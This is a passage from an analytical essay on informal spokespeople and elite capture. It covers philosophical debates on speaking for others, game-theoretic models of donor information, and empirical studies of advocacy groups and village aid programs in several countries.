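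Official consultations can go wrong in the same way, with more at stake. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, discuss REDD+, a United Nations program that helps developing countries cut emissions from deforestation. Its rules require the full participation of Indigenous and local communities, whose living may depend on the forest. In Uganda, the NGOs running the consultation divided the population into groups such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited people to represent each group. None had a mandate from the group. In Nigeria, organizers invited villagers they considered typical, an approach political theorists call descriptive representation. A typical villager may avoid the bias that worries Táíwò, because she is no better off than her neighbors, but she still has no authority to agree to a forestry project on their behalf.

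Townsend and Lupin think Salkin gives audiences too much power. If an audience can make someone a spokesperson just by treating her as one, a government could get a community's consent by talking only to members willing to give it. They propose that someone speaks for a group only if the group authorizes her, she intends to speak for it, and the audience recognizes that she is doing so. An Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, whom the researcher Elizabeth Ganter calls Jay, met only the last condition. Jay kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves, but they went on hearing his opinions as the Indigenous perspective. Eventually he responded to such questions with a blank face.

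The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Townsend and Lupin were responding to an earlier article by Salkin, and in her book she holds that representatives have the power to make concessions for a group only if the group has authorized them. So on her view, too, the hand-picked villagers' consent wouldn't bind their village. They do, however, influence what the audience believes about the village. That influence matters more for capture, because an agency will usually act on what it believes even if the person who persuaded it had no authority.

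### Speaking for others and stepping aside

Jay's blank face protected him from misuse, but it also meant the meeting heard nothing from him. People who are more powerful than those they might speak for face the same problem. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Linda Martín Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her opening cases is the Canadian writer Anne Cameron, who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors. Cameron agreed.

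The Native writers complained of being displaced, because an audience has limited attention and a famous outsider can use it up. Salkin discusses the same complaint about the singer Bono, who claimed to represent the world's poorest people in talks with world leaders. The journalist George Monbiot reported hearing from activist after activist that Bono and others like him had taken the political space that Africans might have occupied.

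But if everyone with access steps back, some people will have nobody to speak for them. Salkin deliberately chooses an unappealing example, registered sex offenders. American laws forbid many of them to live near schools, parks or day-care centers, which can leave them with nowhere to live. Lawyers and scholars have questioned whether the restrictions are necessary or legal, but few elected politicians will risk raising the subject. If unelected advocates kept quiet too, hardly anyone would raise it.

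Lecture notes from MIT on Alcoff's essay list three possible solutions, each with a difficulty. People could speak only for their own group, but groups have no clear boundaries. They could speak only for themselves, but they may then be abandoning a political responsibility to speak out against oppression. Or some people could speak for others while the rest refrain, but someone would have to decide who gets to speak.

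In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak uses "subaltern" to mean people so far from power that the usual channels don't carry their words. She criticizes Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze for suggesting that the oppressed can speak for themselves and that intellectuals need only get out of the way. She argues that intellectuals who say this still choose which voices to relay and how to interpret them, but hide their part in it.

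Spivak's best-known example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri waited until she was menstruating, apparently so that nobody would blame an illicit pregnancy. Years later it came out that she had belonged to an armed independence group and had been unable to carry out an assassination. When Spivak asked about her decades afterwards, members of Bhaduri's family still attributed the death to a love affair. Bhaduri had tried to control how people would understand her death, but with little effect.

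Spivak's criticism applies to Helen. She used her power to decide whose account the public would read when she picked Táíwò, even though she seemed to give up that power by offering to step aside. McAuliffe (2020), in *Ethical Openness in the Work of Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak*, concludes from Spivak's work that racially privileged feminists have to confront their own complicity as part of their political criticism. That is reasonable advice, but an intellectual could take it seriously and still choose the wrong person to speak for a group.

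### What makes a spokesperson answerable

Members of a trade union elect their negotiator, hear her explain the deal she has reached, and can vote her out if they dislike it. She may be a lawyer's daughter who has never worked on the factory floor, but these checks give the members some protection if her interests differ from theirs.

A listener who defers to someone because of a shared identity can bypass all of this. The listener chooses the spokesperson, so the group hasn't authorized her. The group can't remove her either, because she keeps her position for as long as the listener keeps consulting her. As Salkin puts it, "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected." Nobody makes her report back to the group on what she said. Full deference also removes the listener's own examination of her reasons, a check that doesn't depend on the group. These objections don't apply to deferring to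 the union negotiator about what her members want, because her authority comes from them.

Spokespeople can serve a group badly without deceiving anyone. Salkin cites the historian Barbara Ransby on the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. led. Its founders cared mainly about voting rights and dignified treatment in public accommodations. But many Black southerners were destitute sharecroppers who could barely afford bus fare, even after the buses were desegregated. The leaders' causes were just, but they mattered most to middle-class people like the leaders themselves.

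In other cases the spokesperson is wrong about what the group thinks. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as an emissary of the entire Jewish people when he opposed the nuclear deal with Iran. One of his critics replied that 52% of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. American Jews, unlike Israelis, could not vote Netanyahu out of office. They could only contradict him, and they could do so effectively because someone had surveyed them.

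Salkin thinks informal representatives of oppressed groups must consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent, but she does not conclude that informal representation should end. These duties replace some of what elections provide, but a representative who ignores them may face no penalty. Competition may help, since a group can have several informal representatives and a bad one may attract rivals. But audiences rarely listen to many people at once, which is how Bono came to displace others.

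Salkin says audiences should also meet certain conditions before treating someone as speaking for a group. They should have reason to believe that the person knows enough and is willing to do it, and they should have concluded that the group has authorized the person or would do so, and that there is no other objection. Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. Elsabeth's college could easily find out whether the trustee was willing to speak for other wheelchair users, but to find out whether they would authorize him, it would have to ask them, and it could then ask them about the doors directly.

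Even a vote may not protect a group whose spokesperson controls its access to outsiders. *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2003) describes a village association founded by a schoolteacher, the son of a local chief, in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. A European NGO spent two years helping the association improve its internal rules before funding its projects. Two active members and the accountant then helped the NGO discover that the leader had falsified accounts and inflated invoices.

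The NGO asked the association to punish him. Instead, the association's general assembly re-elected him, the accountant lost his job, and members accused the other two of jealousy. The leader admitted keeping a large part of the money and thought he was entitled to it, although the NGO had also paid him a comfortable salary. Ordinary members mostly agreed with him. They said everyone around him had benefited, and it was understandable for a leader to benefit more.

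Their vote was understandable, because without him there would have been no association and no aid, and a small share was better than what they had before. They had the formal power to remove him, but using it might have cut off their only link to the donor. An outsider who looked only at the election would have concluded, correctly in a way, that he had the village's full support.

### Why a better-informed donor can face more capture

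The schoolteacher stole money he had already received. A leader could also gain without stealing, by persuading the donor to pay for a project that mostly benefits the leader. *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion* (Platteau, Somville and Wahhaj, 2014) models that situation. In the model, surprisingly, a donor who learns more about what the poor need may end up paying for a project that suits them less.

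The model has a donor, a local elite and the poor. Only the donor and the elite make decisions. The donor wants to fund what the poor need but has only a noisy signal of it, meaning an impression that contains some error. The elite, whose preferences differ from those of the poor, deal with the donor on the village's behalf. They choose a project to propose, knowing that the donor's information is imperfect. The donor then either funds it or takes an outside option, such as spending the money in another village.

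A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the paradox can arise. The possible projects lie on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is what the poor most want (perhaps a well in their part of the village) and 10 is what the elite most want (perhaps a road to their own fields). If the donor funds a project, the elite gain 6 plus its position on the scale, so even the well is worth 6 to them. If the donor leaves, they get nothing. The elite know that the poor want the well, but they do not see the donor's signal.

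The signal equals 0 plus an error that is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum in either direction. A signal below 0 means that the donor mistakenly thinks the poor want something even further from the elite's taste. The donor funds any proposal that falls within a certain distance of its signal, which we can call its tolerance. A better outside option makes the donor less tolerant. The elite choose the proposal that gives them the highest expected gain:

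| Donor's tolerance | Largest error in the signal | Elite's best proposal | Chance of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a donor has a tolerance of 4 and its error can be as large as 3. Its signal might then be as low as −3, so the highest proposal sure to fall within its tolerance is 1. If the elite asked for 2, they would lose the funding one time in six, and their expected gain would drop from 7 to about 6.7. So they propose 1, which is close to what the poor want. If the donor does some research and cuts its largest error to 1, its signal can't fall below −1, and the elite can safely propose 3. The donor's ignorance had been protecting the poor, because the elite could not tell how a greedy proposal would look to the donor.

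Strictness can also backfire. If the donor's signal can be off by up to 3 and its tolerance is also 3, the elite propose 0, exactly what the poor want. If a better outside option lowers the donor's tolerance to 1, it will fund a proposal at 0 only one time in three, because its signal has to land within 1 of the proposal. A proposal at 2 has the same chance, so the elite gain nothing by being honest and ask for more. In the 2011 working paper version, Platteau and colleagues write that greater tolerance by donors may, under certain conditions, favor the poor. Platteau and Somville (2009), in *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion: Uniformly Distributed Signal*, analyze the case used here, where all errors within the range are equally likely.

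The distribution of the errors matters because flat errors let the elite move along part of the scale without lowering their chance of funding. Normally distributed errors follow a bell curve, with small errors more common than large ones, so every step away from what the poor want lowers that chance at least a little. In this case, Platteau and colleagues find that a better outside option generally reduces capture, as common sense would suggest, but better information is still likely to increase it.

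The invented case behaves the same way when its errors follow a bell curve. With a tolerance of 4, the elite's best proposal rises from about 1.9 to 2.4 and then 3.0 as the standard deviation of the errors falls from 2 to 1 and then 0.5. With the standard deviation held at 2, cutting the tolerance from 4 to 1 lowers the best proposal from 1.9 to about 0.7. A better signal doesn't always increase capture, since improving a very poor one, from a standard deviation of 3 to 2, reduces capture slightly.

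Learning more about a village is dangerous when the donor doesn't also become harder to satisfy. In the last row of the table, the donor is both well informed and strict, and the elite propose exactly what the poor want. The invented donor is also a little naive, because it never asks why the elite chose their proposal. A donor who knew exactly what the elite wanted could work backwards from a request for 3 and offer to fund the well, but real donors seldom know that much about the people they deal with.

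### Paying in stages

Even after the donor has approved a good project, the leader may keep the money, as the schoolteacher did. In Platteau and Gaspart's starting version of this problem, the leader offers villagers a share of the aid, and if they refuse it, nobody gets anything. Game theory predicts that he will offer them almost nothing and that they will accept, so a donor who understands this should not send the money.

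Platteau and Gaspart propose that donors pay in two parts and release the second only if they have found no fraud in the first. The leader could still steal the second payment, since there is no third to lose. Platteau and Gaspart address this by assuming that villagers have a norm of fairness over time, so they will accept a small share but not a smaller one later. The leader sets their share high enough in the first round to keep the risk of detection acceptably low, and then cannot lower it in the second. The remedy also requires that villagers can make him pay what he promised.

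In simulations, paying aid in two installments reduces elite capture but leaves a lot of it in place. The poor receive 75% of the aid in the most favorable setting reported, where donors detect fraud well, care almost as much about later results as about immediate ones, and can move most of the withheld money elsewhere. They receive 31% in the least favorable setting. In both settings, the donor holds back most of the budget for the second payment.

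Impatience weakens the remedy because a donor in a hurry pays more at the start and has less to withhold. Competition also weakens it, because other agencies may already be working in the well-run villages, and a donor that would struggle to spend its money elsewhere has less to gain from planning to withhold it. In one set of simulations, Platteau and Gaspart keep the quality of fraud detection fixed and lower both the weight on later results and the fraction of money that the donor can reuse from 70% to 30%. The second payment shrinks from 73% of the budget to 44%, and the poor's share falls from 61% to 50%.

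Some competing agencies also pay everything at once, either because they don't understand the problem or because they mainly want to stay in business. A leader who can go to them has less reason to accept another donor's conditions, so careful agencies come under pressure to relax theirs. Agencies could agree to blacklist dishonest leaders, but an agency that reports a fraud may lose its own supporters, who tend to see the discovery as a failure rather than evidence of good monitoring. A blacklist may also do little to deter fraud. Platteau and Gaspart know of one man who took nearly all the money for a village project and invested it in a political career. The donor found out, but the man was still living comfortably on the proceeds.

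They don't claim to solve a further problem, which is that withholding the second payment punishes the villagers along with their leader. The people best placed to notice a theft therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### From aid to testimony

The difference in knowledge is the part of these models that applies most easily to spokespeople. A spokesperson usually knows more about the group than her listener does, and she often has some idea of what the listener already believes. If the listener hears from no one else in the group, the spokesperson controls its message much as the elite control the village's proposal. The comparison weakens when listeners can easily hear from several members who disagree.

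In the model, the elite choose their proposal by working out what the donor will accept. But many spokespeople say what they sincerely think, and wouldn't change it for a better-informed listener. Táíwò's selection argument still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting strategically, but the paradox about information does not. The paradox fits better when the spokesperson wants something specific from the listener and has time to prepare, as with a grant application.

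A bigger difference is that donors in the model compare each proposal with their own signal and turn some down, whereas a listener who defers completely accepts whatever the spokesperson says. In the invented case, complete deference amounts to unlimited tolerance, so a self-interested elite would propose 10 and get it. A donor that refuses can take its money to another village, but Elsabeth's college has to do something about its own doors, so its alternative is to ask another wheelchair user.

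Staged payment is the hardest part to apply to spokespeople, because it depends on finding out later what happened to the money, and there is often no comparable way to find out whether a spokesperson reported a group's wishes accurately. Where her claims can be checked, listeners can trust her on small matters first, then on larger ones if she proves reliable. They would still have to avoid punishing the group for her mistakes. If the trustee was wrong about the entrances, the college should stop relying on him, but the people who cannot open the doors will still need them fixed.

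## How often does capture happen, and how much does it cost?

The villagers who re-elected the schoolteacher put up with a good deal of capture, but one village can't show how common capture is. Political scientists studying American advocacy groups have mostly found that groups speaking for marginalized people neglect the worst off among them, though a large study of California found otherwise. Economists studying village aid programs, often with randomized trials, have in many cases found less capture than theory had led them to expect, and when they estimated its cost in Indonesia, it was tiny.

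### Which issues advocacy groups work on

In 2000 the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organizations that represent women, racial minorities or low-income people in the United States, and she interviewed officers at forty of them. She reported the results in *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006) and in her book *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007).

The design depends on how she sorted the issues. Strolovitch, in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, describes four kinds. A universal issue, such as Social Security, affects more or less everybody. A majority issue affects an organization's constituents about equally. The other two kinds each affect only part of the constituency, either a part that is better off than the rest or a part that is worse off. The same issue can fall under different headings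 for different organizations:

| Constituency | Majority issue | Issue of a better-off subgroup | Issue of a worse-off subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Violence against women | Affirmative action in higher education | Welfare reform |
| Low-income people | Welfare reform | Minimum wage | Public funding for reproductive health care |
| Black Americans | Racial profiling | Affirmative action in higher education | Welfare |
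| Latino Americans | Census undercount | Affirmative action in higher education | Welfare |
| Asian Americans | Racial discrimination | Affirmative action in government contracting | Violence against women |

Officers rated their organization's activity on each issue from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). They also estimated how many of their constituents the issue affected, since an organization might reasonably spend less time on a problem that few of them have. Most organizations were significantly less active on the issues of their worse-off subgroups than those of their better-off subgroups, even when the worse-off subgroup's issue affected more people.

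Women's organizations and Black organizations were both far more active on affirmative action in higher education than on the 1996 welfare reform. Economic justice organizations also neglected public funding for reproductive health care, which matters most to poor women. Only 8 of the 66 in the survey had done anything about it, and the average score for all 66 on the issue was 1.16, the lowest in the study.

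Some of those organizations may have stayed away because their members disagree about abortion, which would be a different problem from neglect. The directors whom Strolovitch quotes gave other reasons. One said his organization had done nothing because its focus "has been on economic questions". He thought winning over white men with populist economics was the way to protect liberal positions on social issues. Another said his organization sometimes signed on to such campaigns, but he called them "other people's stuff". Reproductive rights groups were somewhat more active on public funding, but they put much more effort into late-term abortion and private insurance coverage. Each side could assume that the other would handle the issue, and poor women had few advocates on it in either group.

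Strolovitch found that the officers sincerely wanted to represent their disadvantaged members. But they described the issues of worse-off subgroups as narrow, and those of better-off subgroups as if they concerned everyone. Many also expected gains on other issues to trickle down. Táíwò directed the charge of "racial Reaganomics" at academics and their prizes, but professional advocates with no interest in prizes reasoned in much the same way.

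Money probably plays a part too. In *Power to the Partners*, a book on social justice coalitions, Dwidar (2025) notes that these organizations depend on patrons and paying members and have to respond to what they want, even when it conflicts with the organization's own aims. The people who can afford to pay are seldom the worst off, so an organization could drift toward the concerns of its better-off members without any of them asking it to.

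The neglect extends to litigation. Organizations rarely go to court, but they are substantially more likely to do so for a better-off subgroup, according to *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of Strolovitch's research. Some organizations correct the bias through what Strolovitch calls affirmative advocacy. They adopt rules that put the issues of worse-off members on the agenda, recruit board members from those subgroups, and keep close ties with local groups that know them better. Most officers already had good intentions, and such rules help because they don't rely on them.

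The survey's findings depend on officers' own ratings of their work and on Strolovitch's choice of which issue would stand for each subgroup. The survey also measures attention rather than results, so it can't show how much better off poor women would have been if the organizations had worked harder for them.

It is also more than 25 years old. A follow-up survey in 2007 suggested that the gap had widened, with officers far more likely to say that the issues of worse-off subgroups had become harder to pursue. Since then, many more organizations have begun to call their work "intersectional", meaning that they attend to people disadvantaged in several ways at once. Strolovitch's *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress* uses three surveys, interviews and public records to examine whether what these organizations do has also changed.

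### Do coalitions help?

Coalitions seem well suited to issues that no single organization treats as its own. Organizations often sign joint comments on rules proposed by US federal agencies. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) used these shared signatures to study groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor between 2004 and 2014. The groups were significantly more likely to advocate for people with several disadvantages when they commented jointly than when they commented alone.

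However, speaking up jointly did not by itself make them more influential. The influential coalitions had a diverse membership and more money. This fits Strolovitch's survey, in which organizations were somewhat more likely to use coalitions for the issues of worse-off subgroups but put less energy into those coalitions than into their other ones. An organization can sign somebody else's letter with little effort and without changing its own priorities.

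For the 2025 book, Dwidar spent seven years following more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions. The successful coalitions tended to combine members with different constituencies and skills, and to have settled ways of making decisions. In *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, a Convergence article about the research, Dwidar writes that about 45% of social justice coalitions are informal and come together only once or a few times. These do worse on average.

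Diversity within a coalition brings back the original problem because members differ in how much they can put into taking part. Organizations that enter with more resources are more likely to end up leading the coalition, and weaker ones can be left out of important decisions. Dwidar recommends rotating the leadership and giving partners equal roles on decision-making committees.

Coalitions can also win on issues that don't mainly concern the worst off. Dwidar opens with a coalition of about forty organizations that, in 2022, defeated a Kansas amendment that would have let state legislators ban abortion. That was a great success, but the amendment threatened women of every income, so the win doesn't show that the same partners would have worked as hard for public funding.

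### Evidence against the bias

The most direct challenge to Strolovitch's finding is Nhat-Dang Do's *Reliable Representatives* (2024), a study of groups that lobby the California legislature on behalf of Black, Latino or Asian Americans. When a legislative committee considers a bill, its staff write an analysis that lists the organizations supporting and opposing it. Do collected 256,522 of these analyses, for bills from 1997 to 2018, and identified 1,887 racial minority groups in the lists.

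Do counted how often the groups took positions on the issues Strolovitch chose. Latino groups sent about 9% of their letters on welfare and less than 1% on affirmative action in education. For Black groups, the figures were 5% and 2%. Asian American groups sent about 2% on violence against women and 0.6% on affirmative action in contracting. In all three cases, the worse-off subgroup's issue received more letters than the better-off subgroup's. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Do classified every bill in the data instead of relying on one issue per subgroup.

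Do's explanation is that these groups have little money to give, so legislators listen to them only if they seem to represent their communities. The groups' positions are also public and searchable, which makes it harder for them to claim to speak for everyone while working for a few.

The counts may reflect the legislature's agenda as much as the groups' priorities, because an organization can only write letters about bills that legislators have introduced. In 1996, just before the data begin, California voters banned affirmative action in public education and contracting. Legislators then had less to decide about it, while welfare continued to come up. Strolovitch also found that organizations fell short in effort, and a letter takes much less effort than a campaign. Both findings could therefore be right if groups reliably sign letters for their worst-off members but do their hardest work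 for others.

Do also compared the groups' positions with the opinions of 2,000 survey respondents on nineteen policy questions, using education as a rough measure of class. Each comparison produced a score for how far the views overlapped, where 1 would mean the same spread of opinion. Black groups overlapped more with Black men who had more college education (0.77) than with those who had less (0.69). Latino groups, by contrast, overlapped more with less educated Latinas (0.42) than with more educated Latinas (0.36). Most of the other differences were very small.

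This evidence bears on the least defended step of Táíwò's argument, the claim that better-placed members want different things from the rest. On these nineteen questions, respondents' class made little difference to how well the groups matched them. But the questions came from bills that had already reached a legislature, and members of a group may disagree more sharply about what to ask for in the first place.

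### Who got the aid in Indonesia

Economists can measure capture more directly when the benefit is money, because they can find out who received it. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, studied 400 villages where Indonesia's government was expanding a program of cash payments to very poor families. In one neighborhood of each village, they surveyed the neighborhood head and nine households that met the program's family requirements. They asked respondents to name the local leaders and the leaders' relatives, and counted a household as elite if at least two respondents named it.

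They also separated two kinds of leader. Formal leaders hold a government position, while informal leaders are people such as teachers and religious figures whom others look up to. The distinction turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives each kind's advantage over equally poor or rich households without such connections, in percentage points:

| Program | Households receiving it | Formal leaders and relatives | Informal leaders and relatives |
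|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 42% | +8 | −6 |
| Temporary cash aid (2008) | 39% | +5 | −7 |
| Subsidized rice | 75% | +3 | −6 |
| New cash program | about 12% | −3 to −4 | −2 to −3 |

Formal leaders captured some of the older benefits, while informal leaders got less than their share. In the working-paper version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) find that the formal leaders' advantage arises when officials hand out the benefits, not when they draw up the lists.

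The new cash program included an experiment. In half the villages, the government chose recipients by its usual method, a formula that estimates poverty from a household's possessions and other characteristics. In the other half, a village meeting ranked households from richest to poorest, and the poorest got the money. The researchers also varied who could attend the meetings. Those open to everyone drew 59% of households on average, while those for local leaders only drew 15%.

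The researchers detected no capture in the second kind of meeting, where it should have been greatest if leaders use closed meetings to help themselves. One likely reason is that the program was only for the very poor. A village official's cousin can pass as having a middling income, which is enough to qualify for cheap rice, but would find it much harder to pass as one of the poorest people in a place where everyone knows everyone.

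Alatas and colleagues then asked how much the formal leaders' advantage cost. Their rough calculation for health insurance, where the advantage was largest, multiplies three numbers:

0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003.

Formal leaders and their relatives were about 15% of the population and only 9% richer than everyone else. Their advantage of 8 percentage points was about a fifth of the average chance of getting the insurance, which was 42%. Recipients were therefore about 0.3% richer on average than they would have been without capture.

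As with bias in a room, the cost of capture depends on how overrepresented the well placed are and how much they differ from everyone else. Both were small here. Formal leaders and their relatives received roughly 17% of the insurance instead of 15%, and a family 9% richer than its neighbors is still poor by most standards. If the leaders had been twice as rich as everyone else, the same calculation would give a cost of about 3%, which is ten times as much but still not enormous.

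For a more careful estimate, Alatas and colleagues assume that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with half the income, and compare each program with a perfect one that always reaches the poorest households. The health insurance achieved 61.8% of the possible benefit, and would have achieved 62.9% if formal leaders had had no advantage. Ending capture would add about half a percentage point, averaged over the four programs. Collecting accurate information about who is poor would add between 7 and 17 points, depending on the program, so ordinary errors did more than twenty times as much harm as capture.

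This method would miss some forms of capture, such as a headman steering benefits to political supporters who are not his relatives. The study also does not cover money that disappears before it reaches any household. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that capture is costly wherever it exists. The researchers conclude that, at least in the setting they studied, governments should worry less about excluding local leaders and more about running the programs well.

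### Who decides after the meeting

The method of choosing can matter more when villages choose things that everyone will share, such as a well or a road. *Elite Capture of Local Institutions*, by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, reports an experiment in 250 Afghan villages that were electing councils and choosing projects under a national aid program. The researchers randomly assigned two features of the process.

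In some villages, each section separately elected a man and a woman to the council, while in others the whole village voted for the council together. Villages also differed in how they chose their projects. Some held a secret ballot, and others held a meeting where people debated the options before the council decided.

On the whole, the projects reflected what ordinary male villagers wanted. The village elite had substantial influence in only one of the four combinations of rules, where the whole village elected the council and the project was chosen through a meeting. Village-wide elections may have favored men whom everyone already knew, and other villagers may have been reluctant to contradict them in public. Either a secret ballot or separate elections for each section of the village was enough to limit the elite's influence.

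Casey (2018), in *Radical Decentralization*, a review of trials of village aid programs, adds that the secret ballots led to projects further from the headman's house but did not measurably increase the benefits to households. In Indonesia, village-wide votes hardly changed which projects won, though they made people much more satisfied with the result. A fairer process has some value even if the village ends up with the same road, but that value isn't evidence that the old process was taking benefits away from anyone.

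Getting more people to attend meetings is a weaker remedy than changing who decides. Sheely (2015), in *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture*, describes a randomized trial in rural Kenya in which an environmental organization encouraged citizens to attend a local government planning meeting. Many more citizens came, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects they requested or those the organization preferred. The final allocations still differed from the requests, but the pattern of differences changed, which Sheely takes as a sign that the elites had adapted.

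The Indonesian road-building program that Casey reviews had a similar result. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by 40% without a matching fall in missing spending. Making a government audit more likely reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent capture by including more people in meetings. The Kenyan citizens attended and spoke, but the people who wrote the final budget could still do as they liked.

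### What a tarpaulin and an exam showed in Sierra Leone

Researchers in Sierra Leone tried to observe capture without revealing that they were looking for it. They gave each of 236 villages a large plastic tarpaulin, which people could share for drying grain or one family could take to patch its roof. Several weeks later they returned unannounced. Casey reports that 90% of villages were using the tarpaulin, 86% of those for a public purpose. More than half of households said they had benefited directly.

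Some of these villages had taken part in a program that, for every dollar in grants, spent 63 cents on encouraging open and inclusive decision making. Each participating village had about six months of a facilitator's time over three and a half years. The program made no difference to what happened to the tarpaulins or to who spoke at meetings. When researchers offered villages a choice between salt and batteries and watched the discussion, about twenty women attended a typical meeting in the villages without the program and only two spoke, and participation was no better in the villages with it.

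There was little sign that chiefs were stealing, but there was plenty of evidence that women had little say, which a study that tracked only money would have missed.

A later trial in the same area suggests that chiefs can leave a village worse off even when they take nothing. In 2016 the district governments held a competition for twenty building grants of $2,500 each. In *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2018), Casey, Glennerster and colleagues asked each village to nominate five people other than the chief who might write a good application. The nominees and the chief then took a written test of reading, arithmetic and experience with projects. A public lottery determined whether the researchers encouraged the village to put the best-scoring nominee in charge or to leave the application to the chief as usual.

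The villages that drew the nominee did about one standard deviation better in the competition, on average. Left to themselves, chiefs mostly did not give the job to someone more skilled, even though the whole village stood to gain. The inclusion program cost about ten times as much as the test, yet the villages that had been through it did no better than those that hadn't.

This result is a reason not to distrust well-placed people automatically. The winning nominees were better educated than most of their neighbors, so they were elite in one sense, and putting them in charge helped. But their job was technical, and the judges could mark the work without knowing which village had sent it. We can't tell from the trial whether the nominees would have been good at deciding what the village should build.

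Across the trials she reviewed, Casey found that community aid programs improved local facilities and raised living standards a little, but seldom changed how villages made decisions after the project ended. In Congo, for example, requiring equal numbers of men and women on project committees raised women's share of seats from 31% to 47% without affecting which projects the committees chose. She also points out that meetings take time, so rules that require the poorest people to attend can burden them.

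Mansuri and Rao's *Localizing Development*, an earlier review for the World Bank, offers a possible reason for the disappointing results. It distinguishes organic participation, which citizens start themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor tries to create through a project. Flint's residents are an example of organic participation, while nearly all the trials tested induced participation. The review also found that most of the World Bank's own participatory projects paid too little attention to local conditions and had poor systems for learning from mistakes.

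### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they define elites differently. In Indonesia, officeholders and respected teachers had opposite effects on capture, and treating them as one group would have hidden both. Like the teachers, a spokesperson in Táíwò's sense usually holds no office. But the teachers lived among the people they might have cheated, whereas someone who speaks for a group at a distant conference has no neighbors in the audience.

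What is being shared out also matters. Villagers can see who has a new bag of rice, and a household that should have received one knows it didn't. A national organization's agenda is much harder to watch. A poor woman in Ohio is unlikely to learn that an antipoverty group in Washington considered working on her health care and decided against it. An agenda also has less room. Three quarters of Indonesian households could get subsidized rice, but an organization with a small staff can run only a few serious campaigns a year.

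Elites also gain little by capture when they want what everyone else wants. In the Philippines, researchers whom Casey cites found no sign that a village aid program favored the wishes of richer or more educated households, but those households wanted much the same things as the rest. That outcome is reassuring, but it doesn't show who had the power, because the richer households might have gotten their way if the two groups had disagreed.

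Finally, the villagers usually had some way to push back. Afghans could vote in secret, and Indonesian villagers could rank their neighbors in a meeting. Most of the people American advocacy groups represent have no vote on what those groups do. Members can at least stop paying dues, an option that people who never paid them don't have.

By these measures, deference resembles advocacy more than aid. Attention is scarce, outsiders choose the spokesperson, and the people affected may never hear what she said. This resemblance gives some reason to expect more capture than the Indonesian figures suggest, but it is not a measurement.

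None of these researchers set out to measure the capture of deference that Táíwò describes. A study that did would have to record whom listeners consult and how much they change their minds as a result, and then ask the wider group the same questions. Do's comparison of lobbying groups with survey respondents covers only the last part. Researchers have counted who talks at meetings in Sierra Leone and in citizens' assemblies, but those counts don't show whom the other participants believe.

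The harm from captured authority would also be harder to add up than the losses from captured cash. When a headman's cousin receives health insurance that she doesn't need, one poor family goes without. But a mistaken account of what a group wants can affect everyone in the group for years if listeners accept it, as Black southerners had reason to think after Booker T. Washington's speech in Atlanta. Captured authority can also do no harm, if the listeners have no power or the spokesperson happens to be right. An estimate of half a percentage point for Indonesian welfare programs can't be used to tell which outcome is more common.

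### Who benefits from the charge of capture?

Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders, in *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*, object to how aid agencies and researchers use the idea of elite capture. Outsiders call it capture when a village headman decides how to spend project money, but good management when a donor's head office does. The accusation gives the donor a reason to keep control of the money, and Shapland and colleagues think this helps explain why the accusation is popular despite the mixed evidence.

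They point out that most research on elite capture concerns local elites in poor countries and ignores capture by NGOs and donors. They found only two studies, including the Indonesian one, that compared capture by village elites with the mistakes of top-down programs. In both, capture was the smaller problem, but neither study looked at how much the aid agencies kept for themselves.

Shapland and colleagues also distinguish capture from control. A leader who takes an undue share of a project has captured it, but one who dominates the decisions may still make them for everyone's benefit. And village elites are often not very rich. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), was between 0.14 and 0.18 in 177 Senegalese villages, compared with more than 0.6 for the world as a whole. In much of rural West Africa, people with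 a surplus also face strong pressure to share it with poorer relatives.

The argument explains why donors find accusations of capture convenient better than it shows that the accusations are false. The schoolteacher, for example, really did falsify his accounts. Shapland and colleagues count Casey among the reviewers who conclude that capture is generally not a problem, but she is more cautious, reporting little capture in Sierra Leone and more in Afghanistan. The fairly equal villages they describe are in places where labor is scarcer than land, and they accept that where land is scarce, a few families can buy it up and entrench themselves. They also admit that villagers who see nothing wrong with a leader's larger share may have learned to accept their lower status.

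Still, they are right to compare the local elite with whoever would otherwise decide, and this comparison applies to deference as much as to aid. Suppose an administrator at Elsabeth's college doesn't want to pay for automatic doors. He could point out that a student at a Manhattan college is better placed than most people who use wheelchairs, and that the college should be wary of treating her as speaking for them. He would be right, but she still has to wait for someone to open the doors, and the administrator who would decide in her place has never had to.

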